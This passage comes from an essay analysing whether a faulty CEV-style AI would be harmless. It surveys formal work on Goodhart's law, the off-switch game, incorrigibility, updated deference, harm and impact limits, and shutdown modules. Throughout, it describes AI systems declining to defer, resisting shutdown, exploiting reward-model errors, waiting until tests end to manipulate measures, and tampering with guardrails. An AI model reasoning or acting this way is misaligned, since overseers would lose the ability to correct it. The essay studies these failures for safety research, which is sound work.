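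Their theorem concerns features that the objective omits, whereas a CEV might only misjudge how much something matters. Suppose that the AI in the two-goods example maximises ln a + 0.1 × ln b, which gives the second good a tenth of its true importance. It settles on 9.09 units of the first good and 0.91 of the second, worth 2.11 to people, far better than where they started. Now suppose that its objective gets the importance almost right but treats one good as a replacement for the other, so it maximises a + 0.99b. It puts all the resources into the first good, and people's losses are again unlimited.

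An AI can therefore be badly wrong about how much an essential good matters and still do well, as long as it knows that nothing else can replace that good. A CEV that reads everyone's brain is unlikely to overlook water, but it might more easily conclude that wiser people would give up all their privacy for enough extra health.

### Remedies that need a person

One remedy is to stop the AI from changing anything that its objective leaves out. In the two-goods example, the AI would use the eight spare units and stop at 9 and 1, worth 4.00 with square roots and 2.20 with logarithms. Both are big improvements on the start. But the AI has to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. Researchers have tried to do this by penalising changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain hard to do reliably.

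The other remedy is regular correction, in which the person looks at the world at fixed intervals and either gives the robot a new objective or switches it off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of a missing feature at the start for a tiny gain in its score. The safest policy with such a robot is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an "efficient" robot, which takes resources from a missing feature only when it can use those resources.

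If the AI is efficient, the person can keep telling it to maximise whichever features would benefit them most per unit of resources. Suppose the AI has reached 9 and 1 in the logarithmic version. An extra unit of the second good is now worth much more than one of the first, so the person tells the AI to maximise the second. The AI moves resources back, and the person stops it at 5 and 5, the best possible result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies also reaches the best state in more complicated worlds. At each step, the AI trades off only the most and least valuable features and leaves the rest unchanged.

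The proof requires a robot that changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere with their corrections. Yudkowsky's CEV doesn't allow such corrections after launch. If the initial dynamic leaves out something essential, the AI must discover the omission from what it learns about people.

### The same behaviour from opposite wishes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an AI can't learn what people want by observing their behaviour. They model a person as two parts. A reward function R gives a number to each thing the person might do or get, and a "planner", which includes all the person's reasoning, good and bad, turns those numbers into actions. The AI sees only the actions and has to work out both parts.

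Suppose that Fred always takes tea when someone offers him tea or coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How Fred chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| He likes tea and is rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher value |
| He dislikes tea and is anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower value |
| He wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Takes tea out of habit |

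The AI could watch Fred drink ten thousand cups of tea without learning which of the three explanations is true, because all three predict every cup. The same problem arises for any behaviour, however complicated. If we reverse both the reward function and the planner, the actions stay the same because the two reversals cancel out. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

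When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing the reward function and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so the anti-rational Fred is about as simple as the rational one. The Fred who wants nothing may be simpler than any realistic account of a person, because a realistic account needs a lot of detail to specify which of his actions are mistakes. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

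Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a gap in this argument. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right account of Fred is the shortest. They argue that no reasonable language would work like this, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

CEV depends on distinguishing what a person wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, and behaviour alone doesn't reveal the difference. Yudkowsky's helper gives Fred the box with the diamond because it treats his choice of the other box as a mistake, but Fred could also have chosen that box because he wanted an empty one. When Fred plans to kill Steve, the AI has to decide whether hatred is part of what Fred wants or something that distorts his pursuit of it. A brain scan would help, since it might reveal a signal that gets stronger when Fred expects tea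 and a process that picks the option with the strongest signal. But the AI would still need a reason to interpret that signal as desire rather than dread.

An AI that took this problem seriously might do nothing. If it thought that R and −R were equally likely, the expected value of every outcome would be

0.5 × R − 0.5 × R = 0

and it would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. A slight lean towards one side removes this protection. If the AI gives R a probability of 51%, the expected value is 0.51R − 0.49R, or 0.02R. The outcome with the highest R also has the highest 0.02R, so the AI pursues R exactly as if it were certain. If it leans by the same amount towards −R, it behaves like Tomasik's SignFlip.

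The usual reply is that people solve this problem every day when they judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and that they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about people that we did not learn from observation alone. Programmers could give an AI similar assumptions, such as that people usually choose what they want when the choice is simple and they have time to think. This would rule out the interpretation that Fred hates tea but drinks it every morning.

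This reply works well against a complete reversal, which would require a bizarre view of human beings. It helps less with subtle cases, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people differed on which choice in a problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. The programmers of a CEV would have to settle such questions in the initial dynamic. If one of their assumptions were slightly wrong, the AI could predict everything people did and still be mistaken about what they wanted.

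### When the highest score is a mistake

Even with sound assumptions, an AI will make some errors in estimating what people want. If it chooses the plan it estimates would satisfy them best, it will tend to pick one it has overrated. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose the village's AI rates plans for the river. The plans' true values range from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. The AI's ratings are exact, except that one plan in a million gets a thousand extra points by accident, regardless of how good it is. If the AI rates a thousand plans, there is a 0.1% chance that they include one of these accidents, so it will almost certainly choose a plan worth nearly 1. If it rates ten million, the chance rises to 99.995%, so the longer search gives the villagers a worse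 plan on average, worth about 0.5.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this effect with a simple formula:

M = G + ξ

Here M is the AI's measure of a plan, G is the plan's true value and ξ is the error. The effect of selecting plans with very high M depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, which has a light tail, and much more common under a power law, which has a heavy tail.

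If the errors are normally distributed and independent of the true value G, harder selection keeps increasing the true value of the chosen plan. If the errors follow a power law and G has a lighter tail, the true value rises at first and then falls back towards that of a plan chosen at random. Between these extremes, the true value can level off.

A high correlation between the measure and the true value gives little protection when errors have heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how selective an AI can be before harder selection may start to backfire. With a correlation of 0.9, it should accept roughly the top half of the options. With a correlation of 0.99, it can accept the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Their approximate formula for normally distributed errors allows much harder selection. With a correlation of 0.99, the AI could choose the best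 option in about 50 billion before its measure stopped being a useful guide. Two versions of a CEV could therefore agree with people's real wishes equally well in tests and still lead to very different results.

Adding a penalty for unusual behaviour doesn't necessarily help. Companies often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict people's judgements and the language model learns to get high scores from it. The penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from its original behaviour. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a language model can get an enormous reward while almost never changing what it does.

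Suppose that rewards above *t* originally occur with probability 1/t². A model that produces a reward of a million once in every hundred thousand attempts raises its average reward by about 10, but its penalty for departing from the original probability distribution is only about 0.00016. If the tail were light, with probability e⁻ᵗ, the penalty for the same gain would be about 10.

Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, by which they mean only that people get no more value than they would from the original model. If that model was harmless, the result is harmless too by the first standard. They also examined two reward models, both small by current standards. Most of their tests suggested that the rewards had light tails, which makes light-tailed errors likely but not certain. Their guarantee of a good outcome also requires the errors to be independent of the true value, and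 they doubt that this holds in practice.

Results can be much worse if the AI makes its largest errors about its worst plans. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance whatever a plan's true value. But the error distribution has a heavier tail for worse plans, so extreme overestimates are most common for terrible plans. As the AI selects for higher scores, the expected true value of the plan it chooses falls without limit.

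Lighter tails are not always safer in such cases. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give an example in which large errors tend to go with low true values. Plans have an average value of 1 before selection, but this can fall to about one ten-thousandth when the AI accepts only plans that score above 100. With a somewhat lighter tail, it falls to about one millionth. But Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that if true values and errors both follow normal distributions, selection keeps raising the true value even when the two are related, as long as the true values vary more than the errors.

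An AI that can change people may be especially prone to the dangerous kind of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The designers' measure underestimated how quickly this would happen, but it still had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. Among 100,000 versions of the system, the one that scored highest on this measure produced less than 2% of the real satisfaction that the most satisfying version did. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat such a simple simulation as strong evidence, but it suggests that the plans a CEV overrates most might be those that alter people in ways it failed to predict.

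### Random actions and random goals

A return to the average is harmless only if the average is harmless, which depends on what the AI is choosing between. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares choosing actions at random with choosing a goal at random. A robot that moves its joints at random will probably fall over and lie on the floor. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal may rearrange the whole world to achieve it. The paper calls a result catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between these two outcomes.

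This gives some support to the claim that a faulty CEV would be harmless. If the fault makes the AI incompetent, it will probably achieve nothing, like the robot on the floor. The danger comes from an AI that is good at achieving goals but has too little information about which goals to pursue. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, avoiding catastrophe requires at least this much information:

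information ≥ D ÷ p

The information is how many bits the AI's objective contains about what people want. *p* is the best chance that a capable AI has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the ways the world might be. D is larger when safe outcomes are rarer among those that a random goal would produce. The designers have to divide by *p* because they don't know in advance which outcomes the AI will be able to reach. If each safe outcome has a one in a million chance of being reachable, they need to identify about a million of them.

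Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be impossibly large. They consider an AI that writes and runs a company's software, and estimate that fully specifying one outcome could take terabytes of data and that the designers might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But the requirement is very sensitive to these guesses. Suppose that values run up to 1, the threshold for catastrophe is 0.5 and a random goal achieves about 0.001. *D* is then only about 4 bits. Even if *p* is one in a billion, the minimum is 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes.

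A CEV that could read billions of brains might collect far more than 500 megabytes, but that wouldn't make it safe. The theorem gives only a minimum, and the AI could still misinterpret what it read. The main version of the theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is false of human wishes. Marklund and colleagues extend it to outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the information required could still be enormous.

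The theorem also assumes that the designers fix the objective before the AI learns about the world. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI could do better by continuing to learn what people want, but they leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe. Yudkowsky intended CEV to keep learning in this way. But a CEV would not get this advantage if its programmers had accidentally defined people's wishes as a fixed calculation on old records.

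### Optimising less

If hard optimisation turns small errors into disasters, builders could make the AI optimise less. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. A good answer and a mediocre one each appear 49% of the time, and a bad one appears 2% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 because the scoring is flawed. The average quality before any optimisation is 0.743. An AI that always picks the highest-scoring answer will give the bad one every time, which lowers the average quality to 0.4.

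A milder AI only shifts the probabilities towards higher scores. It multiplies each probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The smaller λ is, the harder the AI optimises. At λ = 0.03, the average quality rises to 0.86, because the AI mostly avoids the mediocre answer and still rarely gives the bad one. At λ = 0.005, the average falls to 0.55.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others, then however little information the designers can provide, optimising some objective to some degree does better than acting in ignorance. The proof doesn't show how to find the right degree. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (a 2025 paper on limits to AI optimisation) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore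 needs a principled limit.

Designers can calculate a safe stopping point if they know how wrong the objective might be. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats objectives as directions. Suppose a walker is told to go north and knows that the right direction is within 30 degrees of north. As long as the path stays within 60 degrees of north, every step makes some progress in the right direction. If a cliff forces the path further to the side, the walker may start to undo that progress and should stop.

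This rule guarantees that optimisation never reduces the true reward, but the walker may stop too soon. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. They also found that hard optimisation often did no damage. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 tests in small simulated worlds. The rule is hard to apply to CEV because the builders would need a reliable limit, like the walker's 30 degrees, on the error in their account of humanity's wishes. A team that has made a mistake it doesn't know about may set that limit too low.

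Another method, quantilisation, does not require the builders to know how large the errors are. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) formally defines a version in which the AI ranks a range of possible plans by expected value and picks one at random from the top share, such as the top 1%. With a 1% cutoff, no plan is more than a hundred times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random draw from the whole range. If one plan in a million is disastrous, the AI has at most a one in ten thousand chance of picking one, however much it overrates such plans.

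This protection depends on starting from a safe range of options, such as plans that sensible people might propose. That range may not include anything as ambitious as what a CEV is supposed to achieve. The risk also grows with repeated use. After ten thousand independent choices, each with a one in ten thousand chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

Testing a weak version first may not reveal the right limit on optimisation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several forms of Goodhart's law that tend to appear at different levels of optimisation. At low levels, the AI may choose plans that it has overrated by chance. With more optimisation, it may act on something that is correlated with what people want but doesn't cause it, like someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain. It may then reach extreme situations where its measure no longer works. At the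 highest levels, intelligent agents may manipulate the measure, and they have a reason to wait until the tests are over.

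## Mathematical models of a built-in safe fallback

Optimising less reduces the damage from a faulty objective, but it doesn't determine when the AI should stop. Designers can add a safe fallback for when the AI should no longer rely on its main procedure. The AI might then ask someone for help, let a person switch it off, or refuse any plan that could do too much harm. Yudkowsky's 2004 ban on guessing was an informal rule of this kind. The best formal support for the claim that a faulty CEV would be harmless comes from a mathematical model in which an AI accepts being switched off simply because it is unsure what people want.

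### Letting people switch it off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to do whatever is best for a person but doesn't know how much its plan is worth to her. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose that the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, that switching off is worth 0, and that she knows which value is correct. The robot's options are then worth

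- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot waits because the person will block the plan in exactly the cases where it would hurt her, so nobody has to program the robot to respect the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad, even if it is very confident that the plan is good.

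The person's choice must carry information, however. If she pressed the switch at random, it would tell the robot no more than a lightning strike. For a person who sometimes makes mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the formula

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Δ is the advantage of waiting over the best alternative. The robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². E[π′] measures how much more readily the person allows a plan as it gets better for her, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore waits if it is unsure and she is sensible, but not if it is confident and she is unreliable. Not waiting is sometimes right, as when a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

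A faulty AI might treat competent adults like toddlers. Suppose that the real odds are the same as before, but the AI gives +10 a probability of 0.999 and thinks that people press the wrong button 5% of the time. It calculates

- acting at once: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−20) = 9.97
- waiting: 0.999 × 0.95 × 10 + 0.001 × 0.05 × (−20) ≈ 9.49

It goes ahead without asking. The plan is still worth −2 on average, whereas asking would have been worth 5.3 even if people really made that many mistakes. With these payoffs and this error rate, the AI asks only if it thinks the chance of the bad outcome is at least 2.6%. The village's AI was 99% confident that people wanted the river gone, so it would not have asked. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that an AI with no doubt at all never does best by deferring to an imperfect person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn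 that an overconfident AI will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective, but they left the effects of a wrong model to later work.

### How little human error it takes

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a tiny rate of human error can remove the incentive to defer. A robot assistant is thinking of booking a hotel for Alice. It believes that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value in that range equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking her is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5, so asking has an advantage of only half a point. If she gives a misleading answer with probability ε, asking is worth

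0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Once ε is above about 1.2%, the robot does better by booking without asking. Errors could easily be that frequent, since people sometimes lie about what they want or deceive themselves, and the robot might mishear Alice.

The robot would still choose to hear Alice's answer if it could then ignore it. Neth concludes that an AI can value information about people's wishes without being willing to obey them. Some AIs might not value the information either. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it. An AI that isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly can also have good reason to refuse free information, and a realistic AI should have some doubt about its updating because exact updating is too hard to compute in general.

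One reply is that the robot is right not to ask. If Alice's answers mislead it 2% of the time, a "no" from her would be a mistake only about 16% of the time. But a mistaken "no" would leave her worse off by 45 on average, while a correct one would leave her better off by only 5. This reply is sound as long as the robot's beliefs about Alice are reasonable. Neth accepts the point but says it defeats the purpose of the off-switch game, which was supposed to keep people safe even if programmers couldn't describe human wishes correctly. If safety depends on the AI's starting beliefs about those wishes, programmers have to get those beliefs right, which is presumably just as hard.

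Failures to defer might also be rare. Neth answers that misleading signals are common, and that one failure is enough to cause lasting harm if the AI's plan is irreversible, such as a remedy for climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. His examples show that an uncertain AI won't always defer, but not how often a real one would fail to.

The AI may also have a good reason not to defer to someone who makes no mistakes, if each of them knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and the AI has code that works on only one of them. Only she knows which system she has, and only the AI knows which code it has. On the old system, the old code has a payoff of 3, but the new code crashes the computer, for a payoff of −5. If the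 AI always asks, a user with the old system will refuse, because the code's average payoff for her is −1. Asking therefore stops the old code from running on the only computers where it works. The AI does better by running the old code without asking and asking only about the new code.

A superintelligent CEV would know things about almost every plan that people didn't, so it would often see a downside to asking them. If it ignored people, they could not easily tell whether it had a good reason or a faulty model.

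### A mistake that learning does not correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies what happens when the programmers have made an error in the goal itself. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, an AI learns a person's goal from her behaviour. In Carey's example, her goal depends on a hidden number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A cautious plan is always worth 1 to her. A bold plan is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.

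In one case in ten, the programmers have made a sign error, and the AI calculates the bold plan's value as 2 + 52θ. It then prefers the bold plan whatever θ is, so learning about θ won't change its choice. A faulty AI and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which causes an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The person's gains can't offset this loss, because they never exceed 2.

Giving the AI the option to shut down when told doesn't help, because the faulty AI calculates that carrying on is better. Carey considers several remedies:

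- If the programmers hard-code the AI to obey a shutdown order, the person can order the cautious plan and shut the AI down if it disobeys. She gets 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the other, an average of 0.9. But if the AI can avoid the situations in which the switch works, the losses return.
- If they give the AI a large reward for shutting down, a sound AI shuts down too and achieves nothing.
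- If they compensate the AI for exactly what it would lose by shutting down, a trivial advantage can decide the matter. For example, it may avoid the switch because it has another use for the switch's parts.

The AI could also test its model by predicting people's instructions for a while, and permanently defer to people if it predicts badly. Carey shows how a faulty AI could pass this test. Suppose it treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It correctly predicts that the person will choose "the action", but always performs the bad one itself. If the good action is shutting down, the AI will never shut down.

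A defender of the off-switch game can answer that Carey's AI should have considered that there might be a sign error. If it had, the person's order to stop would have been evidence of one. Carey replies that an AI can't reason about every possible world and set of values, so its designers will have to use approximations, which can also contain errors. He chose the 10% error rate for illustration, so his example doesn't show how likely such a failure is. But it shows that an AI can be uncertain about people's wishes and still be certain of a mistaken assumption.

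### What happens when the AI has learned enough

An AI that considers all the right possibilities may still stop deferring once it has learned more. *updated deference* sets out this objection, and *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes it as the reply from Yudkowsky's institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The AI defers because people know something about its goal that it doesn't. But it might do better to watch them until it knows as much as they do and then act alone.

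In the first example above, waiting for the person's decision was worth 6. Suppose that after a year of watching people, the AI would know whether they wanted the plan and could carry out a better version worth 12. This option is worth 0.6 × 12, or 7.2. The AI would lose it if someone switched the AI off during the year, so it already has a reason to avoid being switched off.

This is not a problem if the AI would learn the right values, as CEV's supporters hope, because nobody would then need to switch it off. The danger is that the AI has a faulty rule for inferring people's values from evidence. It would then reach the wrong values however much evidence it had, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from changing the rule. *Updated deference* adds that CEV does not look like something programmers could write down as a simple function of an AI's observations.

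Permanent uncertainty might seem to solve this. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that some actions can't fully reveal a person's goal, however rationally she behaves. Suppose a villager opens a sluice halfway. If she cares about fish, this is her only good choice, but if she cares about the fields, opening it fully would be just as good. An AI that starts with even odds on the two goals can conclude from this action only that there is a two in three chance she cares about fish.

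According to *updated deference*, though, doubts the AI can't resolve give it no reason to defer. It averages over the remaining possibilities and pursues that average as a fixed goal. If it can't tell whether people want paperclips or staples, it may fill half the universe with each, which by its own calculation is probably better than anything people would do. The off-switch game is therefore a good reason to expect a young, uncertain AI to accept shutdown, but a weak reason to expect the same of a CEV that has finished its extrapolation.

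### Asking for help before acting

An AI could ask for help whenever it meets something unfamiliar. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out when this is enough to prevent a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. At each step, the AI either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the AI's overall chance is the product of these. The AI never sees the chances and can learn only from the mentor.

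In general, the AI must keep asking the mentor. If the share of steps on which it asks shrinks towards zero, then in the worst case its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100%, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. This can happen even when each mistake carries only a small risk. Suppose the AI meets 10,000 kinds of situation, and knowing what to do in one kind doesn't help it with the others. It guesses wrong half the time, and each wrong guess has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. After a million guesses, the chance that it has avoided catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

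The AI can do much better if lessons carry over between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the AI borrows the mentor's choice from a similar situation, the extra risk is at most

L × (distance between the two situations)

where L is a constant. They also assume that the mentor chooses according to a rule from some known class, and that this class is simple enough to learn. Their algorithm follows rules that have matched the mentor's past answers, but it asks when the current situation is too different from any in which the mentor recommended the same action. As the number of steps grows, the AI asks on a smaller and smaller share of them, and the total extra risk compared with following the mentor also shrinks towards zero.

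The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. If situations differ in *n* ways and the AI takes *T* steps, the guaranteed limit on the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly as

T^(−1/(4n + 2))

leaving out constants and logarithms. With one kind of difference, this is 10% after a million steps. With ten, it is still 72%, and it takes 10⁴² steps to reach 10%. The algorithm might ask much less often in practice, since these figures are only upper limits.

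The guarantee also compares the AI with the mentor, so it is of little use if the mentor is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe. Nobody has experience of redesigning a civilisation, so a CEV would have no such mentor for its largest decisions. The AI could also fail to notice that it needs help. For example, if its measure of similarity leaves out the wells, diverting the river might resemble fifty drainage schemes that the villagers' engineer has approved.

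A cautious AI can ask for help and still be useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that, under the right conditions, an AI can achieve nearly as much as its mentor in a world where some mistakes are permanent, while asking for help less and less often. They illustrate the need for help with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an AI has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the AI can't tell which is which without outside information. Designers therefore have to provide a mentor and build the AI to ask for help.

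### Refusing when the risk is too high

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that estimates how likely an action is to cause harm and blocks it if the probability is too high. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence, where one theory is correct but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its predictions, it may overrule the one member who correctly foresees harm. If it always follows the most pessimistic member, it will be safe but may refuse many harmless actions.

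Their method multiplies each theory's plausibility by the chance of harm it predicts. It then selects the theory with the highest product and uses that theory's prediction. Suppose that the village's AI has three theories about what would happen if it diverted the river:

| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wells have their own spring | 0.90 | 1% | 0.009 |
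| The wells depend partly on the river | 0.09 | 30% | 0.027 |
| The wells depend entirely on the river | 0.01 | 90% | 0.009 |

The average chance of harm, weighted by plausibility, is 4.5%. A guardrail that blocks anything above 10% would allow the plan if it used this average, but the cautious method selects the middle theory and blocks it. Even the cautious estimate is much too low if the wells depend entirely on the river. Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough independent observations, the cautious estimate will be at least as high as the true chance of harm, but their general result doesn't specify how many are enough.

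The AI must also have given the correct theory some probability at the start, and different theories must predict different observations. CEV may fail the second condition, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that opposite accounts of what Fred wants can predict the same behaviour. If two such theories disagree about whether Fred would love or hate a plan, observing him more won't help the guardrail choose between them. This is less of a problem for harms that people can observe directly, such as dry wells. Even then, Bengio and colleagues note, an AI might tamper with the guardrail by finding situations in which harm occurs but goes unrecorded.

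### Harm compared with what?

Somebody also has to decide what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues leave this open, though they mention that Richens and colleagues (2022) have proposed a specific framework for quantifying it. A counterfactual definition compares what happens to each person with what would have happened to them in some baseline case:

harm = max(0, U(baseline) − U(outcome))

U is the value of a situation to that person. The formula gives zero if they end up better off, so one person's gain can't cancel another's loss. Suppose a flood would ruin fifty of the village's hundred houses. One plan saves thirty of these and damages no others. A second plan saves forty but ruins ten houses that would have stayed dry. Both plans leave eighty houses dry, but only the second harms anyone, so an AI with a strict limit on harm would choose the first.

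Almost anything a powerful AI does will make somebody worse off, so a limit of zero harm would forbid almost everything. The designers must choose how much harm to allow. They must also give the AI a correct account of U, which a faulty CEV lacks. If the AI's account of U wrongly implies that people would be happier without a river, the AI will record no harm when it takes the river away.

A limit on impact avoids some of this difficulty by counting every change from the baseline, good or bad. Diverting a river is a large impact whether or not people would like it. The designers can subtract a penalty from the AI's score for a plan or impose a fixed cap on impact. Suppose diverting the river has an impact of 100 units and the penalty is 2 points per unit. If the AI mistakenly rates the plan at 1,000 points, the plan still scores 800 after the penalty, and the AI goes ahead. A cap of 20 units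 would block the plan however highly the AI rated it. But a cap tight enough to prevent disasters would also prevent most of what a CEV is meant to do, and the designers must still decide which changes count, since even moving a grain of sand changes the world.

Every limit of this kind also needs a baseline, and inaction can be a bad one. Imagine a surgeon who has opened a patient's abdomen and then has doubts about the operation. If she puts down her instruments and leaves, the patient will die. Give death a value of 0, a badly finished operation 20, life with the untreated disease 60 and a full recovery 100. The harm she does then depends on what we compare it with:

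| Baseline | Harm if she stops | Harm if she finishes badly | Harm if she finishes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stops now (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She never operated (60) | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| She finishes well (100) | 100 | 80 | 0 |

If stopping is the baseline, it counts as harmless by definition, even though it kills the patient. Botching the rest of the operation also counts as harmless. The other two baselines give more sensible answers, but they require the surgeon to know what would have happened in a situation that never occurred.

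A CEV that has been running for a while is in the surgeon's position. Suppose the village's AI has controlled the river for twenty years. The villagers no longer know how to work the sluices, and they have built houses on land that used to flood. If the AI becomes uncertain and switches itself off, the next flood may drown people who would have been safe if nobody had built the AI. That outcome would fail the first standard of harmlessness even though the shutdown worked as intended.

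The AI could instead compare its actions with a world in which it had never existed, but after twenty years it would have to guess what that world was like. If it used the village's original condition as the baseline, it might treat all change as damage and try to prevent children from growing up. If the baseline is a world without the AI and the limit covers all impact, an AI that saves a barn from a flood could reduce its measured impact by knocking the barn down afterwards, because the barn's survival counts as a change. A limit that counts only harm avoids this problem, but it needs a correct account of what people value.

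### Whether the fallback can be simpler than the goal

A fallback is most useful if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the system it protects. Suppose value learning goes badly wrong in 30% of attempts. If the fallback fails 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, only 1.5% of attempts end in disaster. If the fallback relies on the same model of people as value learning and fails in 80% of the cases where value learning does, 24% of attempts end in disaster.

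Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can check rigorously. The module should be able to override the rest of the AI even if the programmers have made large errors in the AI's goal or beliefs. The AI must also have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and should have a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a design is quite feasible, but he does not provide one.

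The module itself could be very simple, but making an AI leave it alone is harder. *The shutdown problem* (2024) describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. It proves three theorems, which suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. A reliable shutdown module may still be possible, but designers will have to build an agent that violates at least one of those conditions.

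The surgeon's example suggests that a safe fallback must also allow for a stop that takes several steps. The surgeon has to close the wound before she leaves, and the village's AI has to return the sluices to people who can use them. These tasks are much simpler than working out what people would want after fifty years of reflection. To close the wound, the surgeon needs to know anatomy but not her patient's deepest values. The villagers can practise taking over the sluices every dry summer and correct whatever goes wrong, as long as the AI still lets them use the controls.

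## Experiments and incidents: what trained systems did when their objective was wrong

Nobody has built an AI that extrapolates people's volitions, so no experiment can show directly what a faulty CEV would do. But experiments with other trained systems can test two general premises behind the claim that it would be harmless. One is that a faulty objective makes an AI incompetent, as Loosemore expected. The other is that a small error in training has only small effects.

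### A reversed sign

Something very like Tomasik's SignFlip happened at OpenAI in 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training GPT-2, a language model that is tiny by current standards, to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a reward model that learned from people's choices of the best of four continuations. From its score, the team subtracted the usual penalty for departing from the original model's way of writing:

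total reward = score − penalty

With 5,000 human choices, this worked well. People preferred the new continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

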